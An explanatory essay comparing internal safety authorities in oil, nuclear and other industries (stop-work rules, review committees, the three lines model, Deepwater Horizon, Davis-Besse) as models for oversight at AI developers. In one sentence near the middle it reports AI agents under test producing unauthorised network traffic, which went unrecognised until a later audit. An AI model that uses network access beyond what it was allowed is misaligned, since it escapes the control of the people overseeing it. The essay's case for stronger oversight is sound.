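# Independent safety authority in other industries as models for AI developers

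## What a safety authority inside a company is

A safety authority is a person or body inside an organisation with a formal role, set by the organisation's own rules or by law, in deciding whether hazardous work may proceed. Ordinary safety staff have no such role. Banks, airlines, drug factories, nuclear plants and aircraft makers all have a safety authority, though its title varies, and its powers range from giving an opinion to shutting down the work. The other party to the decision is line management, the managers responsible for output, cost and schedule.

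The case for putting such a person inside the company starts from the fact that the people who know most about a hazard usually work for the organisation that gains from going ahead. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), a study of rules that make firms do their own safety planning, explains that firms know the most about their risks and how to control them, but left to themselves they tend to produce too little safety because much of the harm falls on other people. An outside regulator wants the safety but needs accurate information that firms would rather not disclose, as the law article *Seeking Truth for Power* (2004) points out. The regulator also often arrives after the important choices have been made.

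Stationing inspectors on site does not solve this problem. American law requires government inspectors to be continuously present in meat plants, and for decades they judged carcasses by sight and smell. Coglianese and Lazer describe how this "poke and sniff" method became inadequate once the concern was bacteria, which inspectors can rarely detect that way. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require each processor to analyse its own hazards, identify where in the process it could control them, set limits at those points and keep records for inspectors to read. This approach handles the knowledge problem fairly well. It does less about the incentive problem, because the people who write the plan still work for the people who want the meat shipped. A safety authority is an attempt to address the incentive problem.

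### Four powers

Imagine a plant that makes a pesticide in a pressurised reactor.

Advisory power is the right to review a decision and make a recommendation while someone else decides. For example, suppose a plant manager wants to run a reactor ten degrees hotter to raise output, and the safety committee recommends against it. The manager can still go ahead. Proceeding against a safety authority's objection is called an override, and it breaks no rule here because the committee's power is only advisory.

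Release power is the power to withhold an approval that a product or activity needs to go ahead. For example, an engineer with release power over a reactor must sign a certificate before it can restart after its annual shutdown. If she finds a bad weld, she can refuse to sign without having to persuade anybody.

Stop power is the power to halt an activity already under way. For example, an operator who sees the pressure climbing in a running batch can cut the feed without calling his supervisor.

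A safety authority that controls standards and waivers has a say over the safety rules themselves. Suppose technicians at the plant must test every relief valve once a year. Production has fallen behind on an order and wants to extend the interval to fifteen months. That requires a waiver, which is formal permission to depart from a safety requirement. Only the chief process engineer, who does not work for production, can grant one. She may refuse, or agree on condition that the reactor runs at lower pressure until the valves are tested.

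Release power and stop power differ in what happens if the person holding them does nothing. The reactor stays cold until the engineer signs the certificate, whereas the batch continues unless the night operator halts it. The operator has to act on incomplete information to interrupt work that is already earning money, and everyone will see what the halt cost, but nobody will see an accident it prevented. Control of standards may matter most, because it sets the criteria for using the other powers. If the rule is that valves must be tested every fifteen months, the restart engineer has no grounds for refusing to sign because a valve was last tested fourteen months ago.

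Job titles are a poor guide to which power somebody holds. *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023), which Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation wrote for its inspectors, says the internal oversight team at a nuclear site should be able to advise management to halt an activity, which is still only advisory power. It also says the team should have to agree before a plant returns to service, which sounds like release power. But the industry's own handbook, the Safety Directors Forum's *The UK Nuclear Industry Good Practice Guide to Independent Oversight* (2025), treats the same sort of check as "concurrence", meaning that the team gives its view on the restart and the responsible manager considers it but remains responsible for the decision. Two sites could each follow a different one of these documents and describe their arrangements in almost the same words.

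*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper about control over advanced AI, would not count advisory power as control. It reserves that word for the capacity to prevent or interrupt an action while doing so can still change the outcome, with somebody answerable for failing to use it. This is probably too strict. ONR wants management to respond formally to a letter of safety concern and to record its reasons when it chooses not to act. A manager who has to do this is in a different position from one who can ignore the letter. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves think the most telling number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to order a stop, and those changes come from advisory power.

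### Independence safeguards

ONR defines independence as freedom from conditions that threaten a person's ability to do the job without bias. In practice, it looks for someone who has no line responsibility for the activity, has no stake in it and did not help shape the decision. An independence safeguard is a rule that protects a safety authority from line management, and eight such safeguards are worth distinguishing.

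A safety authority's independence depends first on who appoints and dismisses its holder. If the plant manager picks the restart engineer, he can pick one who will approve the restart. The power to dismiss her may matter more, since he can use it after seeing how she makes decisions. The usual remedy is to have the board make both decisions, as the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, wants companies to do for their chief auditor. The reporting line determines whom the holder answers to and where an objection goes next. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects independent teams inside nuclear companies to have a direct line to the most senior nuclear safety director and, through that director, access to the board.

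Control over pay and budget can also weaken a safety engineer's independence, though less visibly. A bonus tied to tonnes of pesticide produced gives her a reason to sign off, and a manager who cannot dismiss her may still be able to cut her two inspectors from the budget. Rosenbacke and colleagues reduce much of this to a test of who can fire the supervisor "and who pays the pension".

Access to information is also a safeguard, because oversight staff cannot object to what they have not seen. The Safety Directors Forum wants them to be free to go anywhere, speak to anyone and look at anything their work requires. If some area is off limits, the company must write the exclusion down and have it approved at the same senior level as the team's mandate.

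Legal protection means a law that forbids the employer to punish a refusal, or one that requires the company to keep the post. The last safeguard is a duty to tell an outsider, normally the regulator, about an override. This is stronger than permission to talk, such as the confidential exchanges between oversight staff and regulators that the Safety Directors Forum encourages. An engineer who only has permission must decide whether to risk looking disloyal. A duty to report removes that decision because reporting is then part of her job, and a manager who is considering an override knows that the regulator will be told.

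### Independent on paper

A company can adopt all of these rules and still have a safety authority that depends on the people it checks, most commonly for information. The right to see everything is of limited use to someone who does not know what to ask for. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2023) reports a criticism that oversight staff in general may not realise they see only what the business chooses to show them. He also cites critics writing about banks, who say that such staff are close to the profit-seekers, drift towards their attitude to risk, and often lack the expertise to challenge them.

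A company can fill gaps in its assessors' expertise by recruiting from the operating side, but this can make assessors dependent on the managers they review. The Safety Directors Forum sensibly recommends assessors with standing in the organisation or industry, and encourages larger organisations to move oversight staff into operational jobs to keep their knowledge current. An assessor may therefore challenge a manager one year and want a job from that manager the next. Assessors can also depend on managers for time, because the same guidance has the assessor agree a delivery date for a concurrence report with the manager who requested it. This becomes a problem if the review finds something that needs another month.

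The Forum says that an oversight team's success depends directly on how willing the directors are to be challenged, but a company needs the team most when its directors are reluctant. Rosenbacke and colleagues use institutional theory to describe the extreme case, in which an organisation adopts a structure because it looks legitimate and carries on as before. A contract might include a stop power with triggers so narrow that none ever occurs. They would therefore ask for evidence that somebody has used the stop power or tested it in front of an independent observer, or else a plain statement that neither has happened. They acknowledge that counting stops is not enough, since a high number could mean alert supervision or sloppy work earlier in the process.

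### The three lines model

Large companies commonly organize these roles using the three lines model, which separates people who take risks, people who oversee those risks, and internal auditors. According to Schuett, the model's origins are obscure, but it was probably first mentioned explicitly in 2003 and spread rapidly after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes the standard version, which it last revised in July 2026.

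The board sets the company's objectives, decides how much risk it will accept, and delegates work and money to management. The first line does the work and owns the risk that comes with it. At the pesticide plant, this is the production manager and the shift crews. The second line consists of specialists, such as the plant's process safety department, who help the first line manage risk, monitor how well it does so, and challenge it. Both lines belong to management. The third line, internal audit, examines whether the first two are doing their jobs and reports to the board, which can correct management. Outside auditors may add a further check. All three lines operate at the same time.

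A safety authority usually sits in the second line, although the night operator who controls the feed valve is in the first. Either way it is part of management, and the IIA says second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. The IIA's explanatory paper *The Three Lines Model* (2020) reasons that people who set limits and make decisions about risk are responsible for those decisions, so they can't also give an independent opinion of them. There is therefore a trade-off between power and independence. The restart engineer's signature makes her a party to the decision to restart, so she lacks the independence of an auditor, who doesn't sign off on decisions.

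In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, a commentary on the 2026 revision, Marks complains that the model's second line of "expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge" could include the finance department or a production supervisor. Much of that wording was already in the 2020 version, but the complaint holds. The model is useful for setting out who does what, but whether it makes anyone safer is an open question. In a 2015 survey that Schuett cites, three-quarters of the internal audit professionals who knew the model said their organisation followed it, yet he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest study covers only internal audit. It surveyed 37 audit chiefs at multinationals in Germany, and managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones.

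The regulator stands outside all three lines, with powers that come from the state. At the pesticide plant the division of labour would look something like this:

| | Safety authority | Internal auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to | Senior management, sometimes the board as well | The board | The state |
| Typical moment | Before or during the work | Afterwards, following an audit plan | Licensing, inspections, the aftermath of an incident |
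| Means | Advice, a withheld approval, a halt, a refused waiver | A report | Orders, penalties, loss of a licence |
| Example | Refuses to sign the restart certificate | Finds that six of the last forty certificates lack test records | Orders the reactor to stay shut until the records exist |

### Why AI developers raise the question, and seven places to look

AI developers, the companies that train and release the most capable general-purpose AI models, decide internally whether a model is safe enough to train further, use or release. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outside evaluators can examine models and give warnings but cannot stop anything. It is also at least as hard for outsiders to know what is happening as it is in a meat plant. In May 2026, OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under test but did not grasp its wider significance until an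 audit in July. An outside inspector without their full access would probably have taken longer. It therefore matters who inside the company can block a model's training, use or release, and what happens to them when they do.

Older industries have assigned safety authority in several ways. In oil, gas, chemicals and construction, stop-work authority lets any worker halt a job that looks unsafe. Nuclear power plants refer safety questions to review committees that include people from outside operations management. After losing the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA set up a line of technical authority separate from its programme managers, with control over standards and waivers. Banks have a chief risk officer who heads an independent risk function, a position regulators strengthened after the 2008 crisis. Aviation does nearly the opposite and makes one senior executive, the accountable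 manager, answerable for both safety and its funding. In the European Union a named professional, the Qualified Person, must certify each batch of medicine before the manufacturer can release it. At Boeing, company employees do certification work for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

Together, these arrangements cover all four powers and most of the safeguards, and they operate where delay is expensive. NASA is a public agency, but its managers can feel pressure from a launch date much as they would from a sales target. The arrangements also have long enough records to show how they weaken over time. The Boeing case is included because it is mainly a failure. The regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft, and two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people.

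## Stop-work authority in oil, gas, chemicals and construction

Stop-work authority allows everyone on a site, from the newest contractor to the manager, to stop work. The person closest to the hazard can therefore make the decision, but that person is often the least able to defy a supervisor. Oil companies had such policies before American law required them, and the law came only after a disaster on a rig that already had a stop-work policy.

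### The Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP had hired from the drilling contractor Transocean, was getting ready to leave a newly drilled well in the Gulf of Mexico. Heavy drilling mud was holding down the oil and gas. Before replacing it with seawater, the crew had to check that the cement at the bottom had sealed the well, so they lowered the pressure. The pressure would have stayed low in a sealed well, but in the drill pipe it climbed back to 1,400 pounds per square inch. A second pipe showed no flow, and BP's representatives on the rig accepted a harmless explanation for the pressure reading. The crew went on pumping out the mud. That night gas reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people.

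BP and Transocean had given everyone aboard the Deepwater Horizon the authority to stop work. The federal panel that investigated the blowout reported in September 2011 that the crew's failure to stop work after several hazards and warnings contributed to the accident. Fear is the obvious explanation, and some evidence supports it. In a survey Transocean commissioned a few weeks before the blowout, 46% of the crew members who responded felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

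But fear probably does not explain why work continued after the pressure test, since the people who could have stopped it had persuaded themselves that the well was sealed. About twenty minutes before the explosion, they shut off the pumps to look into another odd reading, but they did not close the well. A right to stop dangerous work is of little use to a crew that does not believe it is in danger. Once the emergency began, it was also unclear whether the captain or the installation manager was in command.

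### What American law now requires

In April 2013 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates oil and gas work in US federal waters, made stop-work authority compulsory. Its explanation in the Federal Register (2013) describes the change as an addition to the safety management systems that operators had needed since 2011. These are documented processes for finding hazards, controlling risks and checking that the controls work.

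eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, the text in force, requires each operator to give all personnel, including contractors, the responsibility and authority to stop work or decline a task when an imminent risk or danger exists. Including contractors matters because most of the people on the Deepwater Horizon did not work for BP. Imminent risk or danger means any condition, activity or practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. The definition sets no limit on how soon the harm must come, so it is broader than the word "imminent" suggests. Several commenters on the draft objected that most offshore operations carry some danger, and wanted the right to apply only to dangers that were significant as well as imminent. BSEE declined because significance is hard to quantify, though it left operators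 some freedom to decide which activities and risks their programmes should address.

Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. The person in charge of the job must make sure that work stops in an orderly way, because abandoning a task halfway can also be dangerous. Work resumes when the person with ultimate work authority decides that the danger has passed or never existed, and the operator must record that decision in writing.

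Ultimate work authority is the final say over activities on a facility. Only one person can hold it at a time, and the holder must be on the facility, even if it is a normally unmanned platform with a crew visiting for the day. When a drilling rig is working attached to a platform, one person must have authority over both. In an emergency, the holder may take whatever action they judge most effective. These provisions address fairly directly the kind of confusion that arose on the Deepwater Horizon.

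The stop-work rules do less for a worker who has stopped a job and still thinks it is unsafe. One commenter wanted the immediate supervisor to decide on restarts. BSEE refused and left the decision with the holder of ultimate work authority, who is responsible for the safety of the whole facility. That person is also responsible for its operations, so line management can restart a job over the objection of the worker who stopped it. The stop-work section does not require the operator to tell BSEE about such an override. The worker may report the danger to BSEE through a hotline, anonymously if she prefers.

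New arrivals must learn the stop-work procedures during orientation, and operators must review them at every safety meeting. A standard statement of the right to stop work must also appear in each job safety analysis, the list of steps and hazards that a crew signs before starting a task. Operators keep records of the training and the reviews, but the record-keeping section does not require them to count stops, so an auditor can more easily check that everyone has heard of the right than that anyone has used it.

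Some commenters argued that stop-work programmes should stay voluntary, and pointed out that workers in past offshore accidents had hesitated to use them for fear of reprisal. BSEE answered that a mandatory programme would make sure all personnel knew their responsibility. This doesn't meet the objection, since workers can know about the right and still be afraid to use it. The rule does require procedures that grant the authority "without fear of reprisal", but the section gives a worker who suffers reprisal no way to complain and no remedy. Another commenter suggested an independent, anonymous survey of safety culture at least every three years, which would have shown where people were afraid. BSEE saw value in the idea but left it for possible future guidance or rules.

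As of mid-August 2026, the two sections on stop-work and ultimate work authority had not changed since 2013. BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) listed a planned revision of the wider safety management rules to cover a newer industry standard, cybersecurity and audits, but its description of the revision does not mention stop-work authority. In June 2026, BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) adopted updated industry standards and amended several neighbouring sections.

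### Norway, Britain and the American right to refuse

In Norway, a company cannot end a formal halt on its own. Section 6-3 of the Working Environment Act (Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority, *Section 6-3. The safety representative's right to halt dangerous work*, official translation) lets the employees' safety representative halt work until the inspectorate decides whether it can continue. She may do this if she considers that employees' life or health is in immediate danger and that nothing else will avert the danger. She must tell the employer at once and give her reason, and she may halt only as much work as she considers necessary. She is not liable for any loss the company suffers as a result.

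In Norway, a safety representative can stop work that she herself considers dangerous, whereas the American definition of danger depends on what could reasonably be expected. Her protection from liability also matters a good deal where a day's lost production costs more than she earns in a year. She works with management outside crises too. The Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority's *Safety Representative* describes her as an intermediary who helps the employer with preventive work.

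Offshore, the petroleum regulator Havtil fills the inspectorate's role. Havtil's *§ 35 Right of the responsible safety delegate to stop dangerous work* lets the safety delegate (the offshore term for the representative) demand that whoever is responsible for the operation halt the work. The work must stop immediately unless the delegate accepts an alternative measure.

Britain strengthened the position of offshore workers after a fire on the North Sea platform Piper Alpha killed 167 people in July 1988. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into connected pipelines after the first explosion, which fed the fire, and Lord Cullen's public inquiry criticised the delay in shutting them down. Managers were responsible for those decisions, and they already had far more authority than any ordinary worker. Since 1989 offshore workforces have elected safety representatives with advisory powers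 to inspect, investigate hazards and take complaints to the installation manager. In 1992 Parliament added protection against victimisation for representatives who use these powers, and general employment law now protects any employees who leave a workplace because they reasonably believe there is serious and imminent danger there.

Most American workers have a narrower right to refuse a dangerous task themselves. It applies when a worker reasonably and in good faith fears death or serious injury, has no reasonable alternative, and has no time to get an inspector. The leading case began in 1974, when two maintenance men at a Whirlpool factory refused to step onto a wire screen. A colleague had fallen through the screen to his death less than two weeks before. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift, and they received written reprimands. In 1980 the Supreme Court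 upheld the regulation that protects such refusals, but noted that it does not require employers to pay workers for work they refuse to do. The regulation also gives workers no power to stop a colleague who is willing to do the task.

### Chemical plants and construction sites

The United Steelworkers guide *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022) collects American rules that give some workers limited stop-work authority at chemical plants and construction sites. Plants that handle large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals must assign responsibility for emergency shutdown to qualified operators. On construction sites, a crane operator with a safety concern must have the authority to refuse a load until a qualified person determines that it is safe.

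California went further for its oil refineries in 2017. Any refinery employee, including a contractor's, may recommend a shutdown to the operator in charge of a process unit, and that operator may shut the unit down without asking refinery management. This gives other employees advisory power and reserves stop power for the operator, which seems reasonable in a plant where a sudden halt can create hazards of its own. Refineries must also record each recommendation and each shutdown, which the federal offshore rule does not require.

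Outside such rules, stop-work authority usually rests on company policy or a union contract. BP has told its workforce that anyone may stop a job that doesn't seem right, and the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, has maintained that all oil workers have stop-work authority. The United Steelworkers say the institute offers no evidence for this. The union is not neutral, since it wants employers to negotiate these powers with it, but its contracts settle matters that a one-line policy leaves open. At Chevron Phillips Chemical, work cannot resume until the affected personnel reach a consensus. At the Delaware City refinery, an unresolved dispute goes from the supervisor to the department manager and the local union president, who report to the refinery manager.

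### Why people carry on

For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (2018), Weber, MacGregor and two colleagues ran ten focus groups with workers in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They reported that stopping work depends on procedures, technical circumstances and the people around the worker, as well as on the individual's willingness to stop. Participants talked about fear of how others would respond, disagreement over how dangerous a task was, job security, and whether colleagues would find them credible. A written policy helped, because a worker could point to it as the reason for stopping, and so did support from managers and the team. Focus groups record what people say about stopping, which may differ from what they do.

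The United Steelworkers list similar reasons. Workers fear dismissal, worry about delay and cost, or think the decision belongs to management. Some have reported hazards before and seen nothing happen.

For his master's thesis, *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, Greenshields (2017) interviewed six people with experience of safety-critical industries in Western Canada. He concluded that formal schemes became counterproductive because of the bureaucracy that followed a stop and the possibility of a reprimand, and that a casual warning to a colleague standing in the wrong place worked better. Six interviews are limited evidence, and a casual warning will not shut down a refinery unit, but the finding is consistent with what researchers saw when they observed people at work.

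*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) contains one of the few published counts of actual stops. It draws on three months of observation at a water utility, mainly of six repair crews with ten operators. On more than half the days observed, a crew stopped at least one job. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs. The definition of a stop was broad, covering any case where a crew considered or decided against finishing a job at the assigned time with its usual members, so many of these stops were closer to ordinary scheduling. Crews handed jobs back because another crew had better tools, because their shift was ending, or because the repair would have cut off customers' water around dinner time.

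Only one stop matched a requirement on a safety checklist. An operator found that a leak was inside a rail corridor and called for a railway observer, without having opened the checklist that required one. Otherwise, crews kept working when they couldn't comply with an item. All but one crew named items they considered impossible, which some ticked anyway and others left blank. They saw no point in handing the job over, since the next crew would face the same item.

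Havinga and colleagues think stopping was easy because nobody treated it as a special event. Dispatchers expected to get some jobs back and did not ask crews to justify themselves. Stopping became harder when customers had no water, when the crew had already dug a hole in the road, or when no replacement crew was available. Havinga and colleagues suggest that employers give crews another way to get the job done that they can arrange themselves, instead of relying on more procedures and assertiveness training. This is good advice where another crew is available, but it is harder to follow on a drilling rig, where everyone is waiting for the same well.

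A stop-work policy can also be used against the workers it is meant to protect. The United Steelworkers advise negotiators to reject wording that gives workers a responsibility or obligation to stop, because an employer can then blame them for an accident they failed to prevent. The federal offshore rule uses the word "responsibility". The union quotes Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who analysed an accident at a Shell plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. She wrote that many companies require operators to intervene when something goes wrong without specifying when they should do so or giving them the information they would need. In her view, such policies do little for safety and serve to place blame afterwards.

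### What a false alarm costs

In a hypothetical example, stopping a job costs the company $1 million, an accident would cost it $100 million, and the chance of an accident if work continues is 5%. Continuing then costs $5 million on average, so a stop that reliably prevents the accident saves the company a net $4 million on average. By the same reasoning, the company should want a stop whenever the chance of an accident is above 1%, although at that level about 99 stops in 100 would turn out to have been unnecessary.

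The worker, by contrast, faces blame 95% of the time she stops the job if her supervisor blames her for every false alarm, because in 95% of cases no accident would have happened. If she keeps quiet, there is a 5% chance of an accident that injures her or gets her blamed for saying nothing. Stopping is the better choice for her only if the accident would be more than 19 times as bad for her as the blame for a false alarm. It easily would be if she is standing under the load, but it may not be if the danger is to people elsewhere, or if forty others also kept quiet and would share the blame.

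| Share of false alarms that bring blame | Chance of blame if she stops | How much worse than the blame an accident must be for her to stop |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | More than 19 times |
| Half | 47.5% | More than 9.5 times |
| One in ten | 9.5% | More than 1.9 times |
| None | 0% | Any harm at all is enough |

The company's costs are the same in every row. Protection changes only what the worker stands to lose, which is enough to align her choice with the company's interest. Her real chance of being blamed may be higher than the figure in the table, because a stop that prevented an accident can look like a false alarm.

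Protection therefore has to cover people who turn out to be wrong. A rule that protected only workers whose fears proved correct would help in one case out of twenty. Workers covered by the Delaware City agreement keep their pay, seniority and benefits even if the unsafe condition is later found not to have existed. The steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs has agreed to weaker protection. It may not discipline anyone who stops work in good faith, but its contract requires it to make up lost earnings only when an investigation or an arbitrator confirms the danger.

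Complete protection has a drawback too. A worker who loses nothing by stopping work might do so when the chance of an accident is one in a thousand, and the company would then lose money on average. Requiring workers to act in good faith limits this without requiring them to be right about the danger.

### Slow and disputed hazards

Even fully protected workers must notice a hazard before they can stop work. A frayed sling or a smell of gas is easy to notice, nearby and immediately dangerous, and a ten-minute halt may be enough to deal with it. Stop-work authority was much less suited to the pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon. The hazard was at the bottom of a well, the evidence was a reading that experienced people had explained away, and anyone who wanted to stop would first have had to win a technical argument.

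Some in the industry now put more weight on checks before a job begins, which are closer to release power than to stop-work authority. A paper summarised in the *HSE & Sustainability* section of JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, re-examines serious events in which investigators had named failure to stop work as a direct cause. It looks instead at whether the job had been safe to start, and traces weaknesses back through the earlier stages of preparation. It presents two case studies in which this approach reduced the number of events.

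A recent Norwegian case shows that a slow hazard can be hard to handle even with strong legal backing. The case was a halt under section 6-3 at the oil company Equinor over noise in AW189 helicopters and its possible link to tinnitus. According to Havtil (2026), the regulator met the company and the safety delegates on four dates between 27 May and 17 June. It then sent Equinor several rounds of written questions about the noise measurements and the assessment of tinnitus, and was still receiving answers on 9 July, before it decided to lift the halt. Hearing damage from noise usually builds up over many exposures, so it is hard for a delegate to identify a single flight to stop.

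## Safety review committees at nuclear power plants

Some hazards at a nuclear power plant develop over years, and it may take a metallurgist, a chemist and a reactor engineer together to work out how serious they are. The companies that run these plants therefore bring safety questions to committees as well as relying on the people on shift. American plants have traditionally had an onsite committee of the plant's own managers, which advises the plant manager, and an offsite committee, which advises the company's senior executives. Both committees can only advise, so neither can keep a reactor shut down.

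### The onsite and offsite committees

An American reactor licence includes technical specifications, which set limits on how the plant may run. The operator cannot change these specifications without approval from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and until the mid-1990s they also contained the rules for both committees. One plant's specifications, on file with the NRC, created a committee to advise the station superintendent on all matters of nuclear safety. The superintendent chaired the committee, so he helped to write the advice he received. The other members were his deputy, the engineers responsible for maintenance, operations, chemistry and other specialisms, a radiation protection specialist and a shift superintendent.

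The offsite committee is further from production. Its rules come from section 4.3, on independent review, of ANSI N18.7, an industry standard for running nuclear plants. The standard is not law, but the NRC's criteria for judging a plant's review arrangements include independent review that meets section 4.3. Regulatory Guide 1.33, the NRC's *Quality Assurance Program Requirements (Operation)* (1978), also endorses the standard as an acceptable way to meet the law on quality assurance at operating plants.

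The typical rules, from the standard and from the model specifications that the NRC issued in the late 1970s, were as follows:

| | Onsite committee | Offsite committee |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | The plant manager | A senior executive, usually a vice-president |
| Members | Managers and senior engineers at the plant | At least five people, only a minority of them from the plant's operating staff |
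| Quorum | The chair and four members | Only a minority of those present may have line responsibility for the plant |
| Meetings | At least monthly | At least every six months after the first year |
| Subjects | Procedures, tests, modifications, changes to the technical specifications, violations, reportable incidents | Safety evaluations of changes, licence amendments, violations, significant incidents, audits of the plant |

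The onsite committee had one useful safeguard, a duty to report overrides. If it disagreed with the plant manager, it had to notify a vice-president and the offsite committee in writing within 24 hours. The manager still made the decision and the report stayed inside the company, but he could not keep the disagreement within the plant.

The limit on line managers kept the offsite committee from being dominated by the people whose work it reviewed. But its members could all be company employees, and the executive they advised might be responsible for the output of every reactor the company owned. A committee that meets twice a year also depends heavily on the papers the plant sends it.

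### Independence from cost and schedule

Quality assurance staff, who inspect and audit the plant's work, have a separate legal safeguard. Criterion I of Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations requires a company to give them enough authority and organisational freedom to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that these are carried out. They must report to a level of management high enough to give them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". Anyone responsible for part of the quality assurance programme must also have direct access to whatever level of management the job requires.

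Appendix B was unusual in naming cost and schedule as the pressures to guard against, but it lets the company decide how to do so. Criterion I does not mention pay or prevent an executive with production targets from appointing or dismissing the head of quality assurance.

The NRC considered going further after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, when part of a reactor core melted. *Task I.F*, the NRC's history of the resulting proposals, lists one to make quality inspectors at construction sites agents of the NRC. In 1981 the NRC adopted four of eleven proposals, including larger quality assurance staffs and clearer reporting levels. It gave low priority to the other seven, including the proposal on independence, and dropped them after a review in 2010 because it considered existing rules adequate.

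The NRC assigned the low priority because, in its view, quality assurance depends on whether management accepts it. A company that wanted to carry on as usual could create a department that looked reasonable but was really a "paper tiger". This is a good argument against writing more detailed criteria, but a poor one against making inspectors agents of the regulator, because their position would then have depended less on their managers' attitude.

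### The Independent Safety Engineering Group

The accident at Three Mile Island began when a relief valve stuck open and operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. Eighteen months earlier a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant of similar design in Ohio, and operators there had made the same mistake. The Ohio reactor was at low power and suffered no damage, but the lesson did not reach the operators in Pennsylvania.

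The NRC wanted engineers at each new plant whose full-time job was to look for such warnings. Under item I.B.1.2 of NUREG-0737, the agency's 1980 list of requirements arising from the accident, applicants for operating licences had to set up an Independent Safety Engineering Group. The group needed at least five full-time engineers, who worked at the plant but reported to a senior technical executive elsewhere, outside the chain of command for power production. Its work was in addition to that of the two committees.

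According to one plant's technical specifications, also on file at the NRC, the group examined how the plant was operating and read NRC notices, industry advisories and incident reports for ways to improve safety. It also checked that people were doing plant work correctly and that human errors were as few as practical. It could recommend new procedures, equipment modifications and maintenance changes, but under the NRC's model wording it was not responsible for signing off work, so it had no release power.

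On paper, this group was the best designed of the American arrangements. Its members worked close enough to the equipment to see problems for themselves, did not answer to the plant manager and had no other job. But plants that already had licences did not need to create such a group, and the requirement was easier to remove than a physical safety system. From 1995 the NRC let operators move the rules for the group out of their technical specifications. Some operators later dissolved the group and divided its duties among other departments.

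### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped sideways. Acid had eaten away the steel beside it. An NRC task force (2002) reported a cavity of roughly 20 to 30 square inches that went through 6.63 inches of carbon steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed to withstand the pressure, was holding back the reactor's cooling water. The GAO (2004), the audit office of the US Congress, called this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

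The water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. When water leaks through a crack, it flashes into steam and leaves the acid behind as dry crystals. Engineers at the NRC and in the industry expected these crystals to do little harm, but tests had shown that boric acid solution from a leaking nozzle could remove about four inches of steel a year. A leak too small to measure directly could supply enough solution to do this.

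Signs had been visible for years. Acid clogged the filters of radiation monitors and fouled the air coolers inside the reactor building, and staff cleaned them repeatedly. Photographs from the refuelling shutdown in spring 2000 show deposits on the lid, coloured red by rust. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002), a set of working notes with some unverified items, records that a 1996 report about acid on the lid stayed open for about two years. None of the cleanings removed all of the acid, and schedule pressure prevented staff from finishing one. Managers knew how much of the lid remained dirty, while junior staff believed it was clean.

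The NRC later took enforcement action over the decision to restart in 2000. One of the apparent violations listed in its *EA-05-071* was that the company had returned the reactor to power before removing the deposits and inspecting the lid.

One more chance to find the damage came in August 2001, when the NRC responded to dangerous cracks at another plant by asking the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its next refuelling shutdown in spring 2002. The NRC began preparing an order to close the plant, then accepted a compromise date of 16 February. According to the task force's notes, three NRC staff members voted for a shutdown after seeing videos of the lid, while 10 to 13 voted to let the plant keep running. The company's response to the NRC's request contained many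 inaccuracies, even though, according to the notes, 12 to 16 people at Davis-Besse had reviewed it.

### Why review did not stop it

The task force's summary lists ineffective self-assessment among ten failings at the plant, but it does not discuss the review committees. FENOC's own report, *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002), drew on more than 120 interviews and suggests why the committees helped so little. It concluded that the plant's process for detailed safety analysis had become less demanding over time. In later years staff did not apply the process to the air coolers, the monitor filters or the acid on the lid.

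The committees existed largely to review such analyses, along with proposed changes and significant incidents. If staff treated a problem as routine and wrote no safety evaluation, the committees had less reason to discuss it. The investigators examined 22 problem reports and found that staff had given them low ratings, treated the symptoms and never considered their combined significance. Managers had to send a proposal to replace a pump for review, but leaving acid on a lid was not a modification, so they could present a postponed cleaning as ordinary scheduling.

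This is probably the main weakness Davis-Besse exposed in the two-committee design, though the committees' membership may also have mattered. FENOC evidently thought its offsite committee, the Company Nuclear Review Board, needed attention. By mid-August 2002, it had completed a separate evaluation of the board, according to the NRC (2004). In September, FENOC's *Davis-Besse Management and Human Performance Improvement Plan* (2002) listed the board among the oversight groups the company would permanently strengthen.

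The quality assurance required by Appendix B did not prevent the damage either. According to the task force's notes, quality assurance staff audited the cleaning of the lid in 2000 and reported a positive finding, even though acid remained on it. The auditors were formally independent from cost and schedule, but this did not ensure that they checked the condition of the steel. The notes also record that staff of the plant's Project Review Group had not watched the videotapes of the lid.

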